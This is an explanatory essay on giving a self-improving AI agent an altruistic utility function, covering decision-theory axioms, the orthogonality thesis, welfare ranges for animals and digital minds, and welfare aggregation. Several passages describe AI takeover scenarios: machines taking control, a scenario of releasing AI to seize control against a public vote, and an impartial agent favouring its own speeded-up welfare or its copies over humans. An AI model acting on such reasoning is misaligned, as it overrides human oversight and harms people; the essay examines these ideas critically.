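# Giving a Self-Improving Agent an Altruistic Utility Function, and What Self-Improvement Adds

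## The question and the ideas it rests on

An altruistic utility function ranks possible outcomes only by the welfare of sentient beings. A being is sentient if it has experiences that can be good or bad for it, and its welfare is how well its life goes for it. Utility functions come from decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices ought to fit with its beliefs and wants. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, whether a person or a machine. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and the agent prefers the action that makes the expected value of that number highest. In most textbook examples the number represents something the agent wants for itself, such as money or a pleasant holiday, but in an altruistic function it rises as the lives of sentient beings go better.

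The first question is whether anyone can build a self-improving agent that cares only about the welfare of all sentient beings. The second is whether improving itself would make that agent better at helping them. Answering yes to one does not settle the other, because an agent might care about others but remain bad at helping them, or become very capable while losing its concern for them.

### Preferences, utilities and the four axioms

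Decision theorists begin with preferences, where an agent prefers one option to another if it judges that option more worth choosing. If nothing is uncertain, the agent only needs a ranking from best to worst, and any numbers that rise in the right order will represent it. Under uncertainty, the agent also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the usual way of measuring this with three holidays. Someone who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until the person has no preference between the two. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, Bangkok scores 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The method would work just as well if the outcomes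 were three states of a stranger's health.

The agent can use these numbers to compare gambles. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of a person deciding whether to spend a year on a boat that has an even chance of being seaworthy. A year on a seaworthy boat has a utility of 200, a year on an unseaworthy one has a utility of 20, and a year at home has a utility of 100 either way. Sailing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than the 100 for staying home, so the person should sail.

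In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved exactly when an agent's preferences fit this pattern. They do so if and only if they meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or rates them equal.
- Transitivity: if the agent rates B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then it rates C at least as high as A.
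- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third option, at the same probability, into both A and B does not change which of them the agent prefers.

Only the zero point and the size of the unit remain arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Each axiom has its critics, and some of their objections are especially serious for an altruistic agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions completeness by asking whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. An altruistic agent would constantly face such comparisons. The usual reply, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that an agent may leave gaps in its ranking as long as it could fill them without violating the other axioms.

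Transitivity has a more practical defence. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, imagines someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. That person drives round in circles and gains nothing. An altruistic agent with circular preferences would waste resources that could have helped somebody.

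Continuity rules out some moral views. For example, an agent that regards one death as worse than any number of headaches would accept a headache for sure rather than run any risk of a death, however small. No gamble between death and perfect health is exactly as bad for this agent as the headache, so its preferences violate the axiom. Defenders of continuity point out that many people who insist they would never stake their lives for ten dollars would accept the small risk of death in crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

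The best-known challenge to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In a version of his example, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn at random. The first lottery pays $2,400 on every ticket. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people choose the first. If both lotteries are changed to pay nothing on tickets 35 to 100, many of the same people switch to the second. Independence forbids this switch, because the change affects only tickets on which the two lotteries pay the same. An aid agency that chose this way between lotteries over lives instead of dollars would have no utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, even if its motives were kind.

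The axioms constrain how an agent's preferences fit together, but as Thoma points out, they prescribe nothing about the content of its ends. An agent can satisfy them whether it cares about every sentient being or only about stamps. If we put a minus sign in front of any altruistic utility function, the resulting agent wants every being to fare as badly as possible, and it satisfies all four axioms exactly as well as the original did. Making an agent benevolent therefore requires something beyond the axioms. For the same reason, philosophers who think that some ends are irrational in themselves regard expected utility theory as an incomplete account of rationality.

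### Why maximizing utility need not be selfish

The phrase "maximizing its own utility" often causes confusion. The early utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure and the absence of pain. Thoma observes that if rationality required an agent to maximize its own utility in that sense, true altruism could never be rational, since nobody could rationally give up pleasure for someone else's sake. But Bentham and Mill were developing a theory of ethics, and modern decision theorists have mostly dropped their definition. Some take utility to measure how strongly an agent desires an outcome, and a person can strongly desire a stranger's recovery without expecting to enjoy it. Others, such as the statistician Leonard Savage, treat utility as a convenient way to write preferences down. On either reading, "its own" means that the preferences belong to the agent,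 and acting on them can benefit anyone.

In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen used the label "definitional egoism" for the habit of calling people egoists who always maximize their own utility, when this means only that their choices are internally consistent. By that definition, a saint with consistent preferences is an egoist. Decision analysts have written altruism into utility functions. Bell and Keeney (2009), in *Altruistic Utility Functions for Joint Decisions*, start from the observation that people care intrinsically about the welfare of others, not merely because law or custom tells them to.

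Savage's older description of an outcome is too narrow for an altruistic agent. He described an outcome as "everything that might happen to the person" who is choosing, which excludes a stranger's illness abroad. Under a wider rule from the philosopher James M. Joyce, which Thoma also reports, a description of an outcome must include every circumstance that would change how much the agent likes it. For an altruistic agent, that includes the welfare of every sentient being its action might affect, which is more than any real agent could list. Joyce accepts that real agents use coarser descriptions, and he considers this rational to the extent that they have good reason to think the full description would lead to the same choice.

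An agent's choice can depend on whose welfare its utility function counts. In an example with invented numbers, option A gives the agent 10 units of welfare and everyone else none, while option B gives the agent none and two other people 4 units each. A selfish function counts only the agent's welfare. An impartial function adds up everyone's welfare, including the agent's equally, and an other-regarding function adds up everyone's except the agent's.

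| Function | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 10 | 0 | A |
| Impartial | 10 | 8 | A |
| Other-regarding | 0 | 8 | B |

The selfish agent and the impartial one make the same choice here, so an observer could not use it to tell them apart. If option B also helps a third person by 4 units, its impartial total rises to 12, which beats 10, so the impartial agent switches to B while the selfish agent stays with A. If B works only with probability p, its expected total is 12p, and the impartial agent chooses it only when p is above 10/12, or about 83 percent. The other-regarding agent chooses B at any probability above zero, because option A does nothing for anyone whose welfare it counts. A machine without experiences has no welfare of its own, so for such a machine the impartial and other-regarding functions always agree.

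The example also assumes a unit of welfare that means the same for everyone, which the axioms do not supply. Two people can rank the three holidays alike and be indifferent between Bangkok and the same lottery, while one finds Cardiff blissful and the other finds it merely the least dreary of the three. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the utilities derived from each person's choices cannot reveal this difference. The theorem covers the altruistic agent's own utility function, but the welfare figures that go into it have to come from another source.

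### What counts as self-improvement

Self-improvement is a change an agent makes to itself, or to a successor it builds, that raises its ability to reach its goals. It becomes recursive when each gain makes the next one easier or faster. For example, an agent that rewrites its planning code to run twice as fast has improved itself once. If it then uses the faster planner to find the next rewrite in half the time, the improvement is recursive.

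This definition measures ability against the agent's own goals, whatever they are, so a self-improving thief gets better at stealing. Whether self-improvement is good for anyone else therefore depends largely on what the utility function contains and whether it stays the same while the agent's abilities change.

Theorists often divide an agent into parts, separating its knowledge from its preferences. The model in *Ethics for Self-Improving Machines* (2011) has a world model, which contains the system's knowledge and predicts the effects of its actions, and a utility function, which ranks the states of the world it might bring about. Omohundro makes the same distinction between an agent's beliefs and its preferences. In such a model, self-improvement can improve the agent's knowledge and planning without changing its utility function. This division is idealized. When the 2011 chapter was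 written, only programs for narrow domains such as chess had separate parts of this kind, and its author expected the workings of any AI that faced real-world decisions to be intertwined and partial, much like those of a human mind.

### From Good to Omohundro

People who imagined self-improving machines soon asked what goals such machines would have. In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities and at some stage take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good expected that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

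Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered the objection that a machine cannot have proper motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain. The first reply is close to Savage's view of utility, in which the numbers describe preferences and need not correspond to any feeling.

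Good also noticed that a machine's aims could affect whether it improved at all. A selfish machine might not wish to design a much better one to replace it, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. An agent with an altruistic utility function would not have that reluctance, because the function values the agent's survival only as a means to helping others. If a successor with the same aims would help others more, the agent has reason to let itself be replaced.

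The classic statement came in 1965, when *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good believed that the survival of humanity depended on building such a machine early. He also called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough, in the sentence as Gizmodo reprints it. Later writers often drop this proviso, as Omohundro did when he quoted Good in 2007. Docility also differs from altruism, because a docile machine does what its owners ask, whatever the effect on everyone else.

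The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that the best way to make a superintelligence beneficial was to give it philanthropic values and make friendliness its top goal. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He expected it to lead to even more advanced versions, both by creating better hardware and by changing its own source code. He thought it could eliminate disease, poverty and unnecessary suffering of all kinds, among other things.

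Good counted only human beings as beneficiaries. Bostrom included all humans and probably many other sentient creatures on Earth, and wanted each to get a significant share of the benefits. He left the exact shares open. If the benefits are vast enough, he reasoned, even a tiny share guarantees a very long and very good life, so it matters more that everybody gets a share than how large each share is. This aim differs from maximizing total welfare, since an agent that cared only about the total might leave some beings with nothing if others gained more from the same resources. Bostrom worried that developers might build the machine to serve only themselves or whoever had paid them. He also feared that a well-meaning team might make a serious mistake in designing the machine's goal and build one that turns the Earth into paperclip factories.

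Four years later, in a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, Omohundro treated the altruistic agent as one case among many. He described rational self-improving systems as devices for converting resources into expected utility, and argued that almost any goal would give a system reason to improve itself. A wealth-seeking agent would use its resources to earn money, and an altruistic one would use them to try to create world peace. But peace is not the same as welfare, since a planet with nobody on it would also be at peace. Omohundro was aware of this kind of danger. He compared choosing a utility function to the stories in which a genie grants exactly what someone asked for, and he called that choice the critical issue.

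### The orthogonality thesis

Good, Bostrom and Omohundro all wrote as if designers could choose the goals of a very able machine. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not enough to support that assumption, because it concerns the consistency of preferences and not what kinds of minds could exist. Bostrom (2012) named and briefly defended the assumption in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, where nearly every point is a possible agent. One such agent might be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

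Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is narrower than what many philosophers mean by rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this attitude irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

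For the same reason, the thesis is compatible with objective moral facts, even ones that motivate anyone who fully grasps them. An agent might plan very well and yet lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis also does not depend on David Hume's doctrine that beliefs alone never motivate, although that doctrine would support it. Some philosophers hold that great intelligence would bring benevolence by itself, and they have to reject the thesis if they mean intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

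Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, because the goal takes up memory and has to connect with how the system makes decisions. An intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The first exception matters for altruism, since an agent has to be able to represent other beings and how their lives are going before it can aim at their welfare. Among agents that can do this, the thesis allows for both an altruistic superintelligence and one that is indifferent to everybody.

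It gives no estimate of how likely either is and does not imply that the altruistic kind would be easy to make. In a footnote, Bostrom warns that giving a superintelligent agent a goal that respects human beings might be hard even for people who knew how to build one. Elsewhere in the paper, he judges that an AI with a simple goal, such as maximizing the number of paperclips, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. The designer of an altruistic agent has to define welfare, which is harder than defining a paperclip, and settle which beings have it. Philosophers have not agreed on either question.

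## Deciding whose welfare counts and how to measure it

### What welfare consists of

Most philosophers defend one of three accounts of welfare. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasures outweigh its pains, and preference theorists to the extent that the being gets what it wants. Objective-list theorists name several goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, and hold that their value does not depend entirely on how the person feels about them. In ordinary life, the choice between these accounts seldom matters. Someone who recovers from an illness, for example, usually feels better, gets what they wanted and can go back to their friends and work. The choice matters much more for an agent that can create new minds and decide what those minds feel and want.

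An agent whose utility function counts pleasure minus pain will cure diseases and relieve hunger as long as these are the most efficient ways to improve the balance. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives reasons to think that a more efficient way will emerge. Human pleasures evolved to promote reproduction, so hunger limits the enjoyment of food, and boredom and tolerance weaken most other pleasures, but engineers could design digital minds without these limits.

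More speculatively, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could also make pleasures stronger than any human can feel. An animal that stays briefly in a fire may lose every future chance to reproduce, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. We would therefore expect evolution to have made the worst pains more intense, second for second, than the best pleasures. A designed mind need not have this imbalance. If that is right, a hedonist agent with enough computing power would get its best results by mass-producing blissful minds, and it would stop funding hospitals once the same money could produce more pleasure in a data centre.

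Counting satisfied preferences does not solve the problem, because an agent can also create minds that are easy to please. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are minds that want at least fourteen stars to exist, or want someone to press a particular red button at least once. Some philosophers exclude wishes they consider unreasonable, such as an obsessive's wish to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Princeton. Others require that the being endorse its own wish, or that it feel joy or stress about the result. Designers could probably meet these conditions with minds that want love, knowledge and company and find all three in a virtual world.

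A preference-based agent must also compare how strongly different beings want things, but von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities have no common unit across beings. Giving every being equal weight would supply one, but a digital thermostat might then count as much as a person. Weighting beings by their bargaining power would avoid that problem but leave the powerless with almost nothing.

A mind in permanent bliss that knows nothing and has no friends does badly on most objective-list theories of welfare. An agent following such a theory would protect schools and friendships as well as relieve pain. Digital minds could still do very well by this standard, since they might know more than any human, have deeper and longer friendships, and pursue ever more elaborate projects without tiring. The designer also has to decide how much pain a gain in knowledge can outweigh, and a very capable agent would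 apply that weighting to everyone.

The accounts also differ on whether a being without feelings can have welfare. Hedonism rules it out, while some preference-based accounts allow it. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, argue that some AI systems deserve moral concern even while nobody knows whether they feel anything. These systems have memories, a model of themselves and goals that work together to guide what they do. Yoshizawa and Kanai accept that requiring sentience remains a serious rival view. An altruistic function gives these systems no weight if they have no experiences.

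People also disagree about how much this omission matters. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists considerations on both sides. Even if welfare without experience is unlikely to exist, there may be so many unfeeling agents that their expected welfare is large. But pleasure and pain may contribute so much more to welfare than anything else that unfeeling agents would add little to the total.

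### Acting when sentience is uncertain

No agent can observe another being's experiences directly, so it has to act on probabilities. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of a button that makes a figure in a video jerk about. There is a 10 percent chance that the figure is a real person; otherwise it is a robotic dummy. Pressing the button would probably hurt nobody, but the chance of harm is still too high to justify pressing it. According to the paper, it is reasonable to be at least 10 percent confident that some existing AI systems have wellbeing.

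An agent can turn such probabilities into weights with a simple formula:

expected weight = probability of sentience × welfare range × number of beings

A being's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare it can have, on a scale where a human's range is 1. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

| Group | Number | Probability of sentience | Welfare range | Expected weight |
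|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Shrimp, low estimate | 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 40 |
| Shrimp, higher estimate | 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 200 |

If the agent can improve every life in one group by the same fraction of its welfare range, it helps the humans under the low estimate of the shrimp's range and the shrimp under the higher one. The priority reverses at a range of 0.025. Under the low estimate, proof that shrimp are sentient would raise their group's weight only to 100, which ties with the humans. In this case, the agent has more to learn from research on welfare ranges than from research on sentience. If it can help one group more than the other, it multiplies each group's weight by the size of the improvement.

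The formula can also give enormous weight to beings that are very unlikely to be sentient. A trillion simple programs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient and a range of 0.01, would have an expected weight of 10,000. That is a hundred times the weight of the 100 humans, and the figure depends on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. A designer could tell the agent to ignore probabilities below some floor, but the agent would then neglect any sentient beings whose estimated probability of sentience was below it.

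Animal ethicists often use a precautionary principle instead, counting the welfare of any animal that might be sentient. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) recounts how ethical concern has spread from mammals to other vertebrates, and then to octopuses and their relatives and to arthropods, such as insects and crabs. The principle can justify a ban on cruelty without a figure for how much each animal matters, but an agent dividing a budget between shrimp and people needs one.

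### Published estimates of welfare ranges

The best-known figures come from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which compared eleven farmed species with humans between 2021 and 2023. Its researchers assumed that hedonism is true and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. They searched the scientific literature for more than a hundred traits that might indicate how intensely an animal can feel, such as the ability to stop one rewarded behaviour and switch to another. They fed the results into several models and ran simulations to get a range of plausible values for each species. Finally, they adjusted the values for how fast each species may experience time and for the probability that it is sentient.

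In 2024 the team turned the work into a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, with revised estimates. The table gives the original figures and the book's means for six of the species.

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean in the 2024 book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.40 |
| Octopuses | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 0.27 |
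| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.073 |

These figures already include the probability of sentience, so an agent should multiply them only by the number of animals. For 10,000 shrimp, the original median gives a total weight of 310 and the book's mean gives 2,700. The 5th and 95th percentiles give 0 and 11,490. An agent could therefore use the same row of the table to justify favoring either those shrimp or 100 humans. The choice of estimate matters because farmers raise an estimated 440 billion shrimp and prawns a year. According to *A review of behavioral testing in decapod shrimp (Caridea) and prawns (Dendrobranchiata)*, it is still unknown whether these animals can feel pain, fear or distress.

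A median of 0.332 compares how intense chickens' and humans' experiences can be at a given moment. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, because lifespan and the actual change in welfare also matter. Rethink Priorities illustrates the calculation with a chicken's range set at a tenth of a human's, so if human welfare runs from −50 to 50, chicken welfare runs from −5 to 5. If a hen in a conventional cage lives at −2.5 and a cage-free hen at −1.25, moving to cage-free housing gains each hen 1.25 units, or 2.5 percent of the 50 units between a human in full health and the neutral point. Moving forty hens for a year therefore does as much good as one year of healthy human life.

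The researchers call the original estimates "placeholders". They are more confident in broader claims. For example, they have 65 percent credence that, assuming hedonism and sentience, the ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates are within a factor of ten of one another. They estimate that dropping hedonism might cut the animal figures by about two-thirds, but not much more. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer stands by the claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than human ones, and expects the numbers to change.

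The numbers could change a lot because of how the researchers produced them. They scored most traits as present or absent, although a chicken's parental care differs from a human's. They suspect that carp and salmon score below pigs and chickens largely because fewer scientists have studied them. The book's averages also depend on how much the team trusted each model. It gave 60 percent of the weight to a model that adds up traits, 30 percent to one based on the nervous system, and 10 percent to one that treats all ranges as equal. Other experts might reasonably choose different weights.

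More data of the same kind may not settle the matter. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* calls this problem underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits several conclusions. An animal with a weaker stress response than another may be suffering less, or suffering just as much and showing it less. The philosopher Višak (2022) argues that the capacity for welfare is the same across species, rejecting the common view that cleverer species have more of it. On that view, the 10,000 shrimp in the invented example would count as 4,000, and the agent would clearly choose to help them.

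### Counting digital minds

Digital beings are harder to count than animals, because many exact copies of a program can run at once and theorists disagree about how many beings result. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network. The paper proposes to count agents by their coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, so instances that share all their aims might count as one agent. This is useful for deciding who is liable when something goes wrong, which is the paper's concern. But if each of the seventeen instances can feel pain, counting them as one agent does not reduce the total pain.

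Yoshizawa and Kanai treat each running copy as a separate candidate for having welfare, but hold that copies with the same contents have the same interests. An agent that counts distinct interests would gain nothing by running an identical copy of a happy mind, whereas one that counts experiences might gain an extra life of pleasure from each copy and would have reason to fill its computers with them.

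The hardware makes counting digital minds harder still. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, points out that the processors running large language models often interweave computations for many chats. Even if each chat would be conscious when run alone, it is unclear what to say about them when they run together.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, avoids part of this difficulty by counting the roles that systems play for their users. One model that supplies a hundred virtual friends counts as a hundred minds. "Mind" here means a system with several observable traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, whether or not it feels anything. On this count, there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, though the plausible range covers several powers of ten.

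How minds are counted can easily matter more than the probability that they are sentient. In an invented example, 500 million virtual companions run on 100 different models, and each mind has a 1 percent chance of being sentient and, if it is, a welfare range equal to a human's. The companions' total expected weight equals that of 5 million humans if every companion is a separate mind, but that of one human if there is only one mind per model.

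Self-improvement complicates this, because an agent with experiences may become a larger beneficiary of its own function. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and they measure the benefit of extra life in subjective time. Suppose an agent with a human welfare range speeds itself up a thousandfold. One calendar year of its contentment now counts as a thousand years. The agent may then score higher on an impartial function by keeping itself content for that year than by keeping 999 people content, even though the function hasn't changed. It would still be impartial, since it would treat any other being with the same capacity the same way.

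Self-improvement can make an agent better at planning without giving it richer experiences. If welfare grows more slowly with a mind's size than the resources needed to build it, the agent gets the most welfare from vast numbers of tiny minds. If welfare grows faster, the agent should concentrate its resources in a few giant minds, and an impartial agent that is already large might choose itself. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

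An other-regarding function, which leaves out the agent's own welfare, may not avoid the problem, because its designer still has to decide whether a copy or successor counts as someone else. If it does, the agent can create copies and give them the resources. Building an agent without experiences would work better, if someone could check that it has none.

### Super-beneficiaries and the sharing proposal

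In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick attacked utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from any sacrifice than everyone else loses. A utilitarian who wants the largest sum of welfare seems obliged to give it every resource. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could make this case real. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They distinguish it from a "super-patient", a being whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status than humans.

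They list nine routes to superhuman welfare. Besides faster thought, stronger pleasures and preferences that are easier to satisfy, these include easy reproduction and a low cost of living. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life for every month of human life. Some routes depend on a particular account of welfare, but a low cost of living matters on almost any view that gives digital minds moral status.

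*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the argument conflates super-beneficiaries with populations produced by rapid copying. A super-beneficiary is an individual that gets more from resources than any human can. The combined claims of a copied population can outweigh humanity's even if none of its members is a super-beneficiary.

The two cases need different remedies. Limits on copying would help when the problem is the number of minds, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that people would accept such limits for themselves if they could produce a baby every few minutes. People who copied themselves might also have to share one vote with their copies. Neither rule would help with a single mind that has an enormous capacity for bliss.

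Ordinary principles of fairness would also be hard to apply. If digital minds had the same right to a basic income as humans, an equal payment could be less than a human needs to survive. If payments instead depended on how much each being would benefit, most of the money would go to the digital minds.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. If the aim is to maximize total welfare, the shared division is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human standpoint, it may be more than 90 percent as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich that 0.01 percent would far exceed all present wealth. They therefore favour making the shared division more likely and the two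 extremes less likely, to hedge against moral error and avoid conflict.

An agent that strictly maximizes total welfare would still refuse the compromise, because its function ranks 100 percent above 99.99 percent and it has no other standard to hedge with. The designer would have to build in the human share, either by constraining the agent or by giving it a function that puts less weight on a group's welfare as the group's total grows.

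The arrangement would be hard to keep stable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. Some people would object to engineering a mind's preferences so that it consents. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default.

### The objection that impartial agents would replace humans

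Critics do not find 0.01 percent reassuring. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, argues that maximizing everyone's welfare impartially could lead to human extinction. It starts from the utilitarian claim that species makes no difference to how much a being's welfare counts. If AI systems become sentient, can feel far more pleasure per watt than people, and can exist in far greater numbers, then the most efficient way to increase total welfare is to give them all the resources. Humans would get nothing, and by this reasoning it would be right to replace them.

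The essay argues that the reserved share avoids the choice between humans and blissful AI systems, and that utilitarians who had to choose would almost certainly choose the AI systems. It describes a scenario in which the public votes to limit AI and keep people in charge. Some utilitarians might see this as a huge loss of future welfare and release AI systems able to take control, even at some risk of extinction.

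To show that the danger is practical, the essay cites personal and professional ties between senior staff at AI companies and effective altruism, a movement it calls utilitarian-aligned. It also cites one researcher's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. Neither is strong evidence of what these people would do, and the essay grants that perhaps none of those it names would endorse extinction. Its argument about the utility function does not depend on this evidence.

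One utilitarian reply is that nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything. Discounting a system's welfare by the probability that it is sentient gives humans little protection, because a system with a 1 percent chance of sentience that produces welfare 10,000 times as efficiently as a human still has 100 times a human's expected weight. The uncertainty is a better reason to wait, because if people die out and their successors turn out to feel nothing, all the welfare is gone and no one can correct the mistake. This reply would no longer apply if science established whether AI systems are sentient.

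Another reply is that morality requires making existing beings happy but does not require creating happy ones. Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict version of this view gives people no reason to protect future generations from climate change, which most would find hard to accept. The reply also stops helping humans once super-beneficiaries exist, because those beings would then have claims of their own. A utilitarian can instead accept moral uncertainty, let other moral views limit how far they maximize welfare, and set aside some resources for humans even while thinking that super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of them.

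As an alternative, AI Frontiers recommends "Eigenism", the view that each individual should weight another's welfare by how closely the two are connected. Parents may then care far more about their own child than about a stranger, and humanity can show concern for AI systems without yielding to them. A utility function built on this rule would be altruistic but not impartial between sentient beings.

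Weighting welfare by connection protects humans only if the weights are extreme. Suppose the function gives each human a weight of 1 and each digital stranger a weight of 0.01. If digital strangers are 10,000 times as efficient at turning resources into welfare, giving them resources still adds 100 times as much to the weighted total as giving the same resources to humans. To favour humans, the strangers' weight would have to be below 0.0001, which comes close to ignoring them.

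The designer also has to specify whose connections count. An AI agent that weights others by closeness to itself might put its own copies first. Weights based on human ties could also favour AIs over some humans, since, as Shulman and Bostrom observe, people may be more closely connected to an AI adviser or assistant than to a distant human stranger. They add that people once used similar arguments for favouring their own group to justify oppressing other people and abusing animals.

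### The danger of leaving non-humans out

The case for including other sentient beings from the start rests partly on that history. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret criticizes the proposal that a superintelligence should do what humans would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Under this proposal, a pig or a digital mind matters only as much as those idealized humans would care about it. Moret compares this to building an AI that carries out only the considered wishes of the chief executive of the company that built it, or only those of men. The chief executive or the men might decide on reflection to treat everyone else fairly, but the people left out would not want to depend on that if a fairer option were available.

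Moret thinks non-humans face the greater risk of neglect, because people tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them. The main evidence is factory farming, in which humans have inflicted immense suffering on animals for the sake of taste. Moret therefore expects worse results from a machine that follows human wishes alone. Some writers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reply that human preferences already include concern for animals, and that a far-sighted AI might be enough to protect them. Moret accepts that nobody knows what people would want after ideal reflection, but regards even a small chance of indifference as serious because so many beings could suffer.

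This could happen in several ways. People might spread wildlife to other planets because they enjoy nature, and many of those animals could lead miserable lives. A superintelligence might create huge numbers of subprograms that can suffer, if suffering helped to control their behaviour as pain does in animals. It might also simulate human history or natural environments in enough detail for the simulated creatures to feel pain. Moret gives no probabilities for these outcomes and treats the reasons for including non-humans as strong but possible to outweigh. Some of the outcomes are much more speculative than others, since wild animals already exist and suffering subprograms may never exist.

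One can accept Moret's argument without accepting that blissful machines should replace humans. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, humanity can thrive without producing extremely bad lives, so a rule against creating them would require people to give up little. The same reasoning does not show that anyone must fill the universe with extremely good lives. But a utility function that simply adds up welfare gives equal value to preventing a unit of misery and creating a unit of bliss.

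## Combining the welfare of many beings into one function

Adding up welfare is only one way of combining it. An agent could judge an outcome by how the worst-off being fares, or give extra weight to gains for those who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. The early utilitarians offered almost no argument for adding. Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies without justifying the sum, and that Mill was not even explicit about summing. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

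### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi considered an agent that ranks lotteries over outcomes for a fixed group of people. His theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Each person's own ranking of the lotteries satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The agent's ranking satisfies them as well.
- If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, the agent rates them equal. If one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, the agent prefers it. Economists call this the Pareto condition.

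Any agent that meets all three maximizes the expected value of a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is its weight, and so on. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) explains that the axioms and the indifference half of the Pareto condition are enough to produce a weighted sum. The other half of the condition makes every weight positive.

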